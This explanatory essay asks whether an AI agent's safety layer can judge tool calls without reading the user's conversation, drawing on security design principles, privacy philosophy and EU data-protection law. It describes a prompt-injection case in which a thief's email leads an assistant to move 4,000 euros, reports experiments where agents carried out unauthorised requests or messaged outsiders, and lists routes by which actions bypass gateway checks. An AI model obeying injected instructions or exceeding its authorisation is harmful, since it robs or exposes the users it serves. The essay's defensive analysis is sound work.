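# Can an AI agent's safety layer judge actions without reading the user's conversation?

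## What is a safety layer for an AI agent, and what would it be blind to?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, such as a bank's payment interface, an email account or a computer's command line. Brooker's *Agent Safety is a Box* describes an agent as models and tools running in a loop towards a goal, and points out that the model's computation has no outside effect by itself. Money moves and files disappear only when a tool runs, so the tool call is a natural place for a check. A safety layer, or guardrail, is software outside the agent that allows, blocks or questions each tool call before it runs.

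The layer needs information to judge a call. The user's conversation with the agent is the obvious source for what the user wanted, but it may also contain things the user has told nobody else. A blind layer is one that technically cannot receive the conversation. Whether it can still judge calls well depends on what else it receives, which is easiest to see by following an agent through one turn.

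### One turn of the loop

A woman uses an assistant that has access to her email and her bank.

1. The user writes. She tells the assistant that she is leaving her husband, names the shelter where she will stay, and asks it to move 4,000 euros from the account she shares with him to an account in her own name.
2. The model reasons about what to do. It needs the account numbers, so it first calls a tool that lists her accounts, and the bank returns the numbers and balances.
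3. The model proposes a tool call, which consists of a tool name and parameters: `transfer(from, to, amount, memo)`. The first three parameters hold the two account numbers and the sum. The memo is a short free text for the bank statement, which the agent writes itself. Suppose that here it is one neutral word.
4. The safety layer decides. In Aravind (2026), in *AgentWall*, an open-source layer for agents on personal computers, a rule can produce three decisions: allow the call, deny it, or ask the user.
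5. If the layer allows the call, the tool runs and the bank moves the money.
6. The result returns to the model as text, and the model either proposes another call or reports back to her.

The order of steps 4 and 5 matters. *AgentBouncer* (2026), a layer for programming agents, uses "mediation" to mean intercepting an operation and evaluating it before it executes, so that a denied operation never takes effect. A monitor that reacts to events afterwards can raise an alarm about the 4,000 euros only once the money has gone. *Kairos* (2026) describes an intermediate design, in which a monitor holds an outgoing effect at the boundary while the agent carries on with a stand-in result. If the monitor later refuses the effect, it has to tell the agent, which would otherwise continue as though the transfer had happened.

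Attackers can exploit step 6 because the model reads tool results as text, which can contain instructions. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material the agent will read, and the agent follows them as if they came from the user. *Agenra* (2026), a system for checking tool calls against installed rules, assumes an attacker who can plant such text in documents, messages or tool results to influence the agent's choice of tool calls, their parameters and their order.

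On a different evening, the same woman asks the assistant to summarise her unread email, having said nothing about her marriage or money. One email comes from a thief who has stolen the login to her own account but has no access to the shared one. It tells the assistant to move 4,000 euros from the shared account to hers. The assistant obeys and proposes a transfer with the same two account numbers, sum and one-word memo as before.

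The two calls are exactly the same. The agent can make the transfer on both evenings because it holds her access to the bank, but she gave her authorisation, meaning permission for this particular action, only on the first. Looking up the holder of the destination account would not help, since the bank would return her name both times. The lookup would help if a thief entered his own account number. *Kairos* describes the general difficulty in terms of provenance, which the monitor can only approximate, and intent, which nobody can specify to it in advance. A monitor that can only allow or block a call must therefore either block legitimate work or let attacks through. Here, blocking both transfers would leave the woman without money on the night she goes to a shelter, and allowing both would let the thief rob her.

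### Six kinds of information

A layer could receive six kinds of information about the transfer, and existing layers differ in which they use. AgentWall is close to a pure parameter check, with rules that inspect details such as the type of action, the target path, the pattern of a command and the destination address. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the auto mode of the programming agent Claude Code has access to the user's messages when it judges calls. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), a guard model from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, uses the most information of the three because it evaluates the agent's entire record, although its online version does so before the agent delivers its final response and not at every call.

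| Kind of information | In the running example | Parameter check: Aravind's AgentWall | With user messages: Anthropic's auto mode | Full record: *AgentDoG 1.5* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User messages | The separation, the shelter, the request | No | Yes | Yes |
| The agent's prose and reasoning | Its plan for the transfer, its replies to her | No | No | Yes |
| Tool results | The list of accounts; on the other evening, the emails | No | No | Yes |
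| Earlier tool calls | The call that listed the accounts, or the one that opened the inbox | At most a count, for rate limits | Yes | Yes |
| The present call | The transfer and its four parameters | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Backend state | Who holds each account, what has already left it | Only if someone adds a lookup | No | Only what tool results happen to contain |

Backend state means facts held by the system that the agent acts on. It is easy to overlook because it never appears in the exchange between user and agent, but some sensible rules can't be applied without it. Brooker gives two rules for an agent that issues refunds, neither of which requires reading what the customer wrote. The first permits refunds below 500, and a layer can apply it using the call and the caller's identity. The second permits one refund per order, up to the original purchase price. To apply it, the layer needs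 the order's price and history, which are in the shop's database.

Earlier tool calls are important because they let a safety layer distinguish the two evenings without reading the conversation. On one evening, the agent listed accounts before making the transfer. On the other, it had just opened an inbox full of text written by strangers. Opening the inbox first is evidence that something may be wrong with the transfer, but it isn't proof, since people do ask their assistants to pay the bills in their inbox.

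A safety layer can therefore be partly blind. Withholding the conversation removes the first row of the table and most of the second, because an agent's replies and reasoning tend to repeat what the user told it. Whether to show the layer each remaining row is a separate choice, and not all of them are harmless to show. For example, a layer that receives tool results but no messages would still get the full text of the woman's emails.

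A layer's position also limits what it can receive. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) compares the positions in use. A control built into the harness, the program that runs the agent's loop, can inspect the tool name, the parameters and the context of the session. A gateway between the harness and the tools gets the content of the requests that pass through it. A monitor in the kernel, the core of the operating system, gets file paths and network addresses but cannot tell which tool or session they belong to, so the transfer would be little more than a connection to the bank.

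A safety layer may receive data without analysing it. Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building company agents, can consult an outside security service before each tool call. Microsoft's published request format has a mandatory field for the user's message, optional fields for the chat history, the agent's explanation of why it chose the tool and the outputs of earlier tools, and a field for the values of the current call. Zenity, a security company that uses this interface, analyses the prompt, the chat history, the earlier outputs and the reasoning. Another security company, CrowdStrike, receives the prompt and recent history in the same request, but its *Microsoft Copilot Studio Collector* analyses only the tool name and parameters. The product therefore judges actions as a parameter check does, but it is not a blind layer, because the shelter's name still reaches CrowdStrike's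 servers.

The stricter version has a precedent in how agents connect to tools. The Model Context Protocol (2026), a standard for those connections, includes the design principle that tool servers should not be able to read the whole conversation. They receive the context they need, and the host application keeps the full history. Under that principle, the bank's server receives the transfer without the reasons for it, so a safety layer that requires the full history needs more access to the conversation than the tool it guards.

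### What the layer inherits from older computer security

In 1972, work on computer security for the US Air Force described a checkpoint that programs cannot bypass, called a reference monitor. It compares every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program with a list of what the program's user is authorised to do. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) applies the idea to agents and credits Anderson with three criteria: the monitor must run on every access, resist tampering, and be small enough for people to verify.

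The criterion of size conflicts with much current practice. The layer in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* meets it by keeping language models out of the decision, so the verdict depends on a single string and anyone can replay it from the log. A layer that uses a language model may judge context far better, but nobody can test such a model exhaustively. *Agenra* notes that even its monitor, whose core has formal proofs, cannot enforce a rule that the policy lacks. A fully verified layer with no rule about shared accounts would let both transfers through.

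In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder drew design principles from experience of this kind, and two of those principles lead to different designs for a safety layer. They picture protection as a wall around each object, with a door and a guard who admits a visitor only if something the visitor possesses matches something the guard knows.

Complete mediation is the principle that a system must check that every access to every object is authorized. This is hard to achieve for agents, because an agent's action can reach its effect by many routes. Toyoda and colleagues counted 15, and the simplest gateway is guaranteed to check only one of them. Five routes bypass any check placed outside the kernel, including background processes that keep running after the call that started them has returned. In a test with 15 actions, a deployment that combined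 the harness's own permissions with a gateway checked all the tool calls, but eight other actions, including file writes and direct network connections, took effect unchecked. Giving the safety layer the conversation would not have changed this, because those actions never passed through it.

Saltzer and Schroeder also warn against remembering the result of an earlier check, because authority can change in the meantime. *AgentBouncer* stores its decisions for the rest of the agent's run, and can extend a permission for one resource to everything beneath it. This saves time when an agent opens hundreds of files, but it is riskier for the transfer. If the woman writes "wait, not tonight", she has withdrawn her permission in the conversation, and a blind layer with a stored approval would not receive that information unless something else passed it on.

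Least privilege is the principle that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder's example is the military rule of "need-to-know". Writers on agents usually apply the principle to the agent. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) translates it into limits on which tools an agent may call and with which arguments, user confirmations, and isolated environments for running code. But the safety layer is also a program, and access to the conversation is a privilege. On this reading, the layer should get that access only if it cannot do its job otherwise. Complete mediation is a reason to grant access, because the guard has to check authority and the woman gave hers in a chat message. One way to reconcile the two principles is to tell the guard that she may pass without telling him why she is leaving.

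Another of their principles, for when the guard does not know, is to base access on permission and refuse by default. That is sound advice for a file system, where someone soon notices a wrong refusal and corrects it. But a blind layer that has only the transfer's parameters and refuses by default stops her as well as the thief.

### Who runs the layer

Saltzer and Schroeder define privacy as the ability to determine whether, when and to whom personal information is released. With a safety layer, the recipient depends on who operates the layer.

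If the model company runs the safety layer, the conversation is already on the company's servers because the model needs it to answer. Auto mode is one such layer, and Anthropic announced it as the default on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. The layer uses the conversation for another purpose but doesn't give it to another organisation, so blinding the layer adds the least privacy in this case.

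A safety layer on the user's own device doesn't have to send data anywhere. AgentWall works this way, with its rules in a file on the user's machine. It also logs every proposed action and decision so that the user can replay them later. On a family laptop, the husband she is leaving could open that log, so running the layer locally protects her less from him than from companies.

An employer differs from other recipients because it has power over the user. Microsoft explains that administrators in Copilot Studio can use the logs of the external checks to track attempted breaches and find vulnerable agents. If the woman had written to an assistant at work, people with a say in her job could read whatever those logs kept of her message.

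If an outside vendor runs the safety layer, the conversation goes to an organisation that had no part in it. According to Microsoft, the agent contacts the external service whenever it considers calling a tool, and sends the user's recent prompt, the latest chat messages and the outputs of earlier tools. Zenity, one such vendor, says it also receives identifiers for the agent, the user and the customer organisation. A company the woman has probably never heard of would then hold the name of her shelter and an identifier for her, because it checked a bank transfer.

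## Why should a safety layer not read the conversation?

The argument for keeping the conversation from the safety layer has four premises:

1. People tell an agent more than any single action requires.
2. Each added reader creates risks of leaks, reuse and self-censorship.
3. No person or program should read personal data unless its purpose needs them.
4. Judging an agent's actions does not need most of the conversation.

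It follows that the layer should not receive most of the conversation. Premise 3 is a moral claim, while the other three are empirical and could be overturned by evidence. The argument also doesn't establish that the layer should read nothing. If the layer needs one sentence of what the woman wrote, it may read that sentence under premise 3. Anyone who thinks the layer should read none of the conversation must therefore show either that it can learn the same fact elsewhere, or that nobody can reliably separate that sentence from the rest.

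Premise 1 follows largely from the way people use agents. On a bank's transfer form, the woman would have entered two account numbers, a sum and perhaps a memo. A chat window has no fields, so she explains her situation, which helps the agent. If it knows about the separation, it can choose a harmless memo for the bank statement. Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues (2026) point out in *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* that agents work from the meaning of a request as well as from structured fields, which makes it hard to determine what data a task requires. The agent may well need her whole explanation, even though almost none of it is required for the transfer itself.

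The risks in premise 2 are better documented for some readers of a conversation than for others. Kochar and colleagues describe tracking code inside AI chat services that sends prompts, conversation titles and conversation links to companies that depend on advertising. Roberts (2019), in *Privacy in the Republic*, gives a British example of reuse, in which large construction companies kept a database of 3,200 workers they regarded as troublemakers, reportedly with information from the police. Employers could use it to shut a worker out of the industry. Healy (2005), in *Posner forgets himself*, calls the spread of American foreign surveillance to people inside the country "mission-creep" and attributes it to agencies' tendency to watch everyone because they can.

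Self-censorship depends on whether users believe they are being watched. Richards (2013) argues that surveillance of people while they think, read and talk can deter them from trying out new or controversial ideas. If the woman knew that a security company would receive her messages, she might leave out the shelter or not ask for help at all. Simon, writing in the *Boston Review*, is less troubled, since people conform all the time when others are watching and the pressure can be benign. Simon's point is fair for a user who thinks twice before harassing a neighbour, but much weaker for someone planning an escape. These cases make the risks credible, but none involves a safety layer, so they don't show how large the risks are for a security vendor with strict contracts and short retention.

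Many privacy laws contain a version of premise 3. Kochar and colleagues want to measure necessity against the task the user authorised, because companies define their own purposes as broadly as "improving services". "Keeping agents safe" could become just as broad. The premise restricts a safety layer much more if the layer's purpose is only to check whether the woman permitted this transfer.

### At what point does she lose privacy?

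Philosophers disagree about whether the woman has lost anything if nothing leaks, nobody reuses anything and she never hears of the layer. This matters for a layer that could read the conversation but does not, such as CrowdStrike's.

Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, ties privacy to the norms of particular contexts, which govern what information is appropriate to gather and how it may be passed on. Zimmer (2005), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, gives the example of a patient, who can appropriately tell her doctor about her physical condition but not about her salary.

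Later versions of the theory describe each flow of information by five parameters: the sender, the receiver, the subject, the type of information and the transmission principle. The transmission principle is the condition under which the information flows, such as consent or professional confidentiality. Here are the parameters for three flows on the night of the transfer, assuming that an outside vendor runs the layer:

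| Parameter | She writes to the assistant | The layer receives the conversation | The bank receives the transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | The woman | The agent's platform | The agent, acting for her |
| Receiver | The assistant and the company that runs it | The security vendor | Her bank |
| Subject | She, her husband, the shelter | She, her husband, the shelter | She and her husband, as account holders |
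| Type of information | The separation, the shelter's name, the request | The same | Two account numbers, a sum, a memo |
| Transmission principle | In confidence, to get help | Because the vendor screens every call | On her instruction |

The first two flows carry the same text, but their senders, recipients and conditions differ. According to contextual integrity, those differences can make an acceptable flow unacceptable. The flow takes place when the vendor receives the conversation, even if the vendor never reads it, because Nissenbaum counts transmission and transfer as flows in passages from her book *Privacy in Context* that Internet2 reproduces.

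Safety layers are too new to have settled norms. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) summarises Nissenbaum's recommendation to consider the interests of the people affected, ethical and political values, and the purposes of the context when a new practice challenges an old norm. In an example from *Would You Mind Being Watched by Machines?* (Müller, 2009), a bank that notices an unusual card payment contacts the customer to rule out fraud. We don't expect the bank to read her letters first. By analogy, a safety layer should examine an agent's transfer and, if in doubt, ask the user about it without first reading the conversation.

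Other philosophers define privacy without reference to context. Shmatikov sets two such definitions side by side in *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*. Charles Fried identifies privacy with control over information about ourselves, and Ruth Gavison with a limit on other people's access to us. The definitions conflict over information that somebody holds but never looks at. The woman loses privacy under Fried's definition when the vendor receives her messages, but under Gavison's only if someone reads them.

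Macnish (2018), in *Government Surveillance and Why Defining Privacy Matters in a Post-Snowden World*, defends the access account with an example. He leaves his diary in a coffee shop and returns half an hour later to find it on a stranger's table. She has kept it shut and made sure nobody else could read it. He thinks his privacy is intact, even though he had no control over the diary while it was gone. He draws the same conclusion about messages that intelligence agencies collect in bulk but never open.

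American officials have used a similar idea to defend bulk collection. In *Surveillance by Algorithm*, Schneier reports that James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, compared the stored data to a library in which very few of the books are ever read, and counted only reading as collection. Schneier replies that, by this definition, a friend with thousands of books at home would have collected only the few he had opened.

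Macnish does not side with the officials, however. He argues that someone who takes control of his information makes him vulnerable and raises the risk that someone will read it. Since he can't know whether anyone has, he must act as if they had. He thinks this can harm him more than an actual privacy violation would. On his view, a vendor that stores the woman's messages unread would make her less secure without violating her privacy. She is also worse off than the diary's owner, who could at least see the stranger's face and hear her explanation.

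The republican account comes from a tradition in political philosophy that defines freedom as the absence of domination. Someone dominates you if he can interfere in your choices at will and you have no control over that power, even if he never uses it. Roberts applies this to privacy by imagining that others learn his browsing history. They may never mention it, but they can now change his options whenever they like. In *A republican account of the value of privacy*, Roberts (2015) extends the point to people who don't know they have lost privacy and suffer no interference afterwards. Nissenbaum drew on the same tradition in a lecture, arguing that wholesale data collection is wrong because it gives the collector the power to curtail people's freedom, whether or not the collector uses it. Schneier describes the lecture in *Helen Nissenbaum on Regulating Data Collection and Use*.

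On this account, a safety layer is objectionable if it can read the conversation, even if it never does. The vendor's staff could learn where the woman is going, so her safety depends on them never looking. A policy against looking helps only if she or someone acting for her can enforce it. Roberts thinks citizens can control such power by helping to make the rules that govern it. Engineers can also remove the power by building a layer that cannot receive the conversation.

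The philosopher David Archard, whom Roberts quotes, thinks that only someone with a weak personality would be unable to act merely because others know something private. Roberts replies with surveys, including a 1972 British inquiry in which respondents ranked privacy first among seven social and civil rights issues. The surveys show that people value privacy, but not that a power nobody uses makes them less free. The woman's case doesn't depend on them, because Archard accepts that people fear how others may use what they know, and in her case one such use would be telling her husband where she is.

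### The theory that also seems to require reading

Contextual integrity provides one of the best arguments against letting a safety layer read the conversation. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian apply the same framework to the agent's actions. They treat an action as a flow from whoever requested it, through the agent, to whatever it affects. The sender is whoever made the request, who may be the user, a stranger or another agent. The receiver is whoever gets the result, the subject is anyone whose data or interests are at stake, and the type of information includes the kind of tool call. The transmission principle is the authority for the action, meaning what the user has agreed to and any limits she has set.

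In the running example, the layer can get the type of action and the receiving account from the call, and the account holders' names from the bank. Neither source shows who requested the transfer or on what authority. Both facts depend on what happened before the call, and the authority is in the conversation. A theory on which the layer should not read the woman's messages therefore also implies that the layer cannot judge her transfer without information in those messages.

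In one of the paper's test cases, an agent receives an email from a contracts department inviting it to confirm receipt of a document. The agent should reply if the user asked it to confirm receipt of contracts, but not if she asked only for a summary of her legal mail. The email and the reply can be the same in both cases, so whether the reply is right depends only on the user's instruction.

Their formal argument concerns two situations that look identical to the decision-maker, although the action is right in one and wrong in the other. Whatever its policy, the decision-maker must take the action with the same probability in both. In the example of the woman's two evenings, let *p* be the probability that a blind layer, which sees only the call, allows the transfer. It lets the thief's transfer through with probability *p* and blocks hers with probability 1 − *p*, so the two error rates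 always add up to 1. A layer that allows the transfer 90% of the time blocks her 10% of the time and lets the thief through 90% of the time.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian add that the proof does not show that such pairs of situations always exist, because that depends on what the decision-maker can verify. A designer who stops a layer from reading the conversation removes one way to tell the situations apart and has to provide another. Reading everything does not guarantee a correct decision either. In their attack experiments, emails with invented permissions often persuaded agents that could also read the user's real instructions.

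How much context does a judgement need, then? Two of their experiments suggest that it may be much less than the whole conversation.

The first used 300 scenarios from email, programming, project management and finance. In each, the user let the agent handle a certain kind of request from a certain person, without spelling out what was excluded. The person then asked for something outside that scope. When the agent had seen no earlier requests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out 29.9% of these improper requests, Gemini 3 Pro 32.2% and GPT-5.4 36.2%. After one to ten ordinary requests, the rates fell to 7.0%, 24.2% and 24.5%. The models still carried out over 90% of proper requests.

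Both versions of the test included the user's permission, so the improvement came from a record of routine business. A safety layer might get part of such a record from earlier tool calls, which don't have to include private details such as someone's reasons for leaving a marriage.

The other experiment used 100 email threads in which a colleague asked the agent both to do an internal task it was allowed to do and to send an outsider a message that nobody had approved. GPT-5.2 sent the message in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. The researchers then added the user's statement that communication with outsiders needed her approval, without any personal background. Violations fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two models.

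These results are encouraging for premise 4, but the experiments tested agents rather than separate safety layers, and the users stated their permissions fairly clearly. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian warn that real users delegate casually and ambiguously. A layer could interpret "Move 4,000 euros from the shared account to mine" without more context, but it would need the rest of the conversation to work out the amount in "Take out what I'll need for the first month."

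The answer also depends on what the layer has to judge. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian include a further step in which the agent checks whether an action is legitimate, for example whether it serves the user's interests and adequately protects other people's. The husband owns part of the shared account. To judge whether 4,000 euros is a fair sum for her to take, a layer would need information about their incomes, debts and marriage, and the conversation might not contain enough of it. Premise 4 is plausible if the layer checks only whether she authorised the transfer, but probably false if it judges whether the transfer is right.

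A safety layer may also read context to protect privacy. Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI* describes PrivacyChecker, a tool that identifies the five parameters of each flow, decides whether to allow it, and can run as a gate before the agent acts. In one example, it lets an agent send a résumé but removes a Social Security number found in earlier emails. In a test of such leaks, it reduced the leak rate from 33.06% to 8.32% for GPT-4o and from 36.08% to 7.30% for DeepSeek-R1. If the woman's assistant were about to write the shelter's name in the bank memo, a checker like this could stop it.

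The argument still holds because catching leaks and checking authorisation are different purposes, and under premise 3 each may use the data it needs. However, a layer that doesn't read the conversation may protect the woman from the vendor while protecting her less well from her own assistant.

### Does software that reads harm anyone?

Richard Posner, an American judge, argued in a 2005 newspaper article that "machine collection and processing of data cannot, as such, invade privacy". His reason, quoted on the privacy law blog TeachPrivacy, was that a computer is not a sentient being. He added that sifting the data by computer first keeps most private material from any human reader. If he is right, an automated safety layer could read every word the woman writes without wronging her.

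Müller replies with a dilemma. If a machine understands the data it analyses, it has breached privacy much as a person would. If it doesn't, a human being has to finish the analysis, and that person breaches privacy. The second case doesn't quite fit a safety layer, which can block a transfer without understanding the woman's situation or telling anyone about it. The dilemma is stronger against layers that send doubtful cases to a reviewer or keep logs for an administrator.

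The ACLU, an American civil liberties organisation, denies that the most important issue is whether the observer is a computer or a human. It grants that a more intelligent eavesdropper matters, but only because intelligence determines what the eavesdropper flags or retains about people. On that view, a language model is a more serious concern than the keyword searches Posner had in mind, because it can infer from a few messages that a woman is in hiding.

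A distinction Posner draws in *Privacy, Surveillance, and Law* limits his claim. He separates a pure interest in concealment, as when someone is embarrassed to be seen naked, from an instrumental one, as when someone fears that others will use the information against them. Software may spare the woman embarrassment, but it does little for her instrumental interest if it produces a log that her husband or an employer can open, or if it misreads her situation and blocks the transfer.

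*Algorithms and the Privacy Torts* (2025), a survey of court decisions, found a similar divide in the law. Courts generally accept that an algorithm can carry out an intrusion or a disclosure, but they are more sceptical of claims that someone made private facts public by revealing them to an algorithm.

Posner is right about a software layer that reads the conversation, returns only "allow" or "block", and keeps nothing. It exposes the woman to much less than a human reader would. But she can't check that it keeps nothing, and on the republican account an operator who could change that setting tomorrow still has power over her.

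### If the model company already has the text, what does one more reader add?

The company that runs a hosted model already has the conversation. Mainz (2022), in *Inferences and the Right to Privacy*, strengthens this objection by defending the principle that someone who has obtained information legitimately may draw any inference from it without violating anyone's right to privacy. Under this principle, if the company may read the woman's request to answer it, it may also infer whether she authorised the transfer.

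The objection largely succeeds for a layer that the same company runs on the same servers, although using the text a second time still creates opportunities for logging and human review. It doesn't extend to an outside vendor, because Mainz's principle covers inferences by someone who already has the information, not passing it to anyone else.

Giving an outside vendor a copy of the conversation can almost double the risk that a breach exposes it. Suppose the vendor and the company that already holds the conversation each have a 1% chance of a breach in a given year, and that the breaches are independent. The chance of at least one breach is then 1 − 0.99², or 1.99%. If both copies are on the same servers, one breach exposes both, so the second copy adds little risk.

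Kochar and colleagues show that the chain of services handling a user's data can be longer than the user expects. Services that route requests between applications and models, such as OpenRouter, can inspect prompts and tool data. In their travel-booking example, the user's name and dates reach a travel agent, a hotel agent and a booking system, although the user typically knows only the first point of contact. The hotel needs the user's name to provide a room, but a security vendor that judges the booking from its parameters has no comparable need for the conversation behind it.

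### Can she simply agree to it?

Consent can change whether it is wrong for a safety layer to read the conversation. Consent is one of the transmission principles in contextual integrity, and Macnish notes that people who hand over control of their information actively choose to favour some other interest. The woman might want a layer that reads everything if it is better at stopping thieves.

The problem is how companies obtain consent. Nissenbaum (2011), in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, argues that clearer privacy policies will not fix the usual model of consent, because it assumes that people can understand everything relevant when they agree. A user may accept an assistant's terms months before the conversation that matters. The woman might have accepted them when she used it for recipes. Kochar and colleagues add that an agent may disclose data to downstream companies that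 the user does not know about and cannot control. The woman also cannot consent for her husband or the shelter, though her messages concern them too.

These reasons don't justify refusing a user who wants the layer to read the conversation and understands what that involves. Kochar and colleagues would make data minimisation the default and allow exceptions only where the user has demonstrably given informed consent. For example, when a particular transfer looks doubtful, the layer could ask the woman to show it one message, so that she would know what she was revealing and why.

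### What about harm to other people?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that privacy can hide domination, degradation and physical harm to women and others. The woman's husband may also have an assistant, and his conversation with it could reveal that he is trying to find her. If reading that conversation would prevent an assault, preventing the assault should take priority over his privacy, and none of the theories above implies otherwise.

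A reason to read the husband's conversation is not enough to justify reading everyone's. Müller explains that programs looking for very rare and dangerous activity have to avoid missing it, so they flag many innocent people. If such a program lists 200,000 suspected terrorists, nearly all of them are innocent. He also denies that being flagged is sufficient legal ground for breaching someone's privacy. An agent's tool calls may also reveal a danger without the conversation. For example, a safety layer can see the calls if the husband's assistant starts searching for shelters and looking up his wife's phone.

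Reading every conversation would be justified only with evidence that it would prevent serious harm that the agent's tool calls do not reveal, and enough of that harm to outweigh the harm from keeping extra copies of the conversations. Those copies also endanger people who never used the assistant, such as the women already living in the shelter, who depend on its location staying secret.

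## What does data protection law require of a safety layer?

The third premise of the moral argument, that nobody should read personal data they don't need, is a legal duty under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. The duty falls mainly on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. A security vendor that runs the layer on the controller's instructions is a processor and has fewer duties. The woman has no duties under the GDPR when she writes to her assistant, because the regulation exempts purely personal activities, but the exemption doesn't extend to the company that provides the assistant.

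### Purpose, minimum and default

Article 5(1)(b), on purpose limitation, allows an organisation to collect personal data only for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, and bars it from later processing the data in a way that is incompatible with those purposes. Article 5(1)(c), on data minimisation, requires the data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose.

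Like Kochar and colleagues, Britain's data protection regulator warns that organisations may define purposes too broadly (ICO, *Data protection and privacy risks*, part of its 2026 report on agents). If the safety layer's purpose is only to check this transfer, it doesn't need the shelter's name.

On a natural reading, the word "adequate" also sets a lower limit on data, so a layer that gets too little to do its job complies no better than one that gets too much. If the layer blocks the woman because it can't tell her from a thief, its data are inadequate for the purpose.

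Article 25 requires organisations to build these principles into their systems. Data protection by design requires the controller to put suitable safeguards in place when it chooses its technology, and to keep them in place while it processes data. Data protection by default means that, unless someone changes the settings, the system must process only the data necessary for each specific purpose. This limit applies to how much data is collected, how far it is processed, how long it is stored and who can access it.

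The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 4/2019 on Article 25 Data Protection by Design and by Default* (2020) are the EU national regulators' joint official interpretation of Article 25. The article binds all controllers, whatever their size, as the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth notes in *EDPB Publishes Guidelines on Data Protection by Design and by Default*. According to *Guidelines on Data Protection by Design & Default*, from Moldova's National Center for Personal Data Protection, controllers should be able to demonstrate that their measures work; a sentence in a privacy policy is weak evidence of that.

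Companies that use Copilot Studio with a vendor such as CrowdStrike, which receives the user's message but doesn't analyse it, might have to explain why the vendor receives the message at all. Saying that the vendor doesn't analyse it is a weak answer, because Article 25 covers access as well as use.

Article 35 of the GDPR requires an impact assessment before any processing likely to create a high risk for people. The controller has to describe the processing, assess whether it is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks and how it will address them. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), published by the AEPD, Spain's data protection regulator, says that using an agent doesn't automatically trigger this duty, which depends on the processing the agent carries out. A company that already has an assessment should review it when it adds an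 agent. Giving an outside vendor all users' conversations would be a good reason to carry out an assessment.

### How the EU's highest court tests necessity

The most useful recent case involves SNCF Connect, a French rail ticket seller that required online customers to identify themselves as "Monsieur" or "Madame". The association Mousse complained to the CNIL, the French regulator, which rejected the complaint in 2021. Mousse challenged the decision, and the French Council of State referred the question to the Court of Justice.

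In January 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that data are necessary for a contract only if they are "objectively indispensable" to performing it properly (case C-394/23; *GDPR and rail transport*, 2025). A railway can carry passengers without knowing their titles and can greet them with a generic phrase.

A company can also rely on a legitimate interest of its own or of someone else. That basis fails if the company didn't tell customers about the interest when it collected the data, if it processes more than is strictly necessary, or if the customers' rights outweigh the interest. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *CJEU Case C-394/23 / Judgment* reproduces the court's general test, under which processing is unnecessary if the company could reasonably achieve its objective "just as effectively by other means less restrictive" of people's rights. The court cited its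 July 2023 ruling on Meta (C-252/21) for this test.

After the ruling, a vendor can't justify receiving conversations by showing that its competitors receive them too. The CNIL had pointed out that addressing customers by title was general practice in France, but *ECJ tightens standards for the criteria of necessity* (2025), by the law firm Taylor Wessing, reports that social conventions don't count in assessing necessity. The court also held that a customer's right to object has no bearing on necessity, so offering an opt-out doesn't make it necessary to read conversations. The burden of proof is on the controller, according to *All aboard*, by the law firm Bristows.

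In October 2024, the EU's Court of Justice ruled against Meta again, in a dispute over its use of data collected outside Facebook for advertising (C-446/21). The court held that minimisation prevents Meta from targeting advertising with all the personal data it obtains, without limits on time or type of data (National Law Review, *CJEU Rules that Principle of Minimization Limits the Personal Data*, 2024). A model company that already holds the conversation would likewise have to justify what it passes to its own safety layer.

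### The test applied to the transfer

None of these rulings concerned an AI agent or a security check. Applying them to the case of the woman's 4,000 euros requires interpretation, and a court might disagree with any step of that interpretation.

Having a legitimate purpose is the easiest requirement for a safety layer to meet. In its judgment on train tickets, the Court of Justice of the European Union (2025) quotes a passage of the GDPR's preamble that treats fraud prevention as a legitimate interest, provided that the processing is strictly necessary. The AEPD takes the same view of cybersecurity measures for agents, which must also be proportionate. Stopping a thief from emptying the shared account is a much more important purpose than personalising a greeting.

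The AEPD applies data minimisation to each operation within a process as well as to the process as a whole. In its example of an agent that answers emails, the agent needs the recipient's name to send a reply but not to check its spelling, and it can send the reply without analysing the text. By analogy, the safety layer needs only the details of the transfer and some evidence that the woman asked for it, even if the agent needs more.

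The layer might be able to get that evidence less intrusively. The AEPD gives another example, in which a company wants to know whether an employee is on the guest list for an event. The company could download the whole list, or it could ask the organiser about that one name. Similarly, a safety layer could ask the woman, "Do you want to move 4,000 euros to this account?", or receive a short record of her instruction without the surrounding conversation.

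The answer then depends on the words "just as effectively". Reading the conversation fails the test if one of these alternatives stops as many thefts and lets as many genuine transfers through, but the test does not rule out reading if the alternatives perform much worse. If a layer that reads everything stopped 98 thefts in 100 and one that asks the woman stopped 97, the case law gives no way to weigh that one theft against the privacy of everyone whose messages the layer reads. A controller would need measurements to argue either side, and because it bears the burden of proof, missing measurements count against reading.

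Even if the law permits reading the conversation, the controller must limit that reading to what is strictly necessary. The safety layer might need the sentence asking for the transfer, but not the name of the shelter.

The last step is to balance the interests. The court's judgment refers to what people can reasonably expect when an organisation collects their data. The woman can expect her bank and her assistant to look for fraud, but she is much less likely to expect a security company to learn where she will sleep. The husband and the shelter's residents also have interests. But the theft would harm the woman herself, so her interests don't all favour secrecy.

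Sending the entire conversation to an outside vendor would probably fail this test, because a much smaller extract could show whether she made the request. A layer that reads only her latest instruction and is run by the model company would be much more likely to pass, particularly if the company told her about it.

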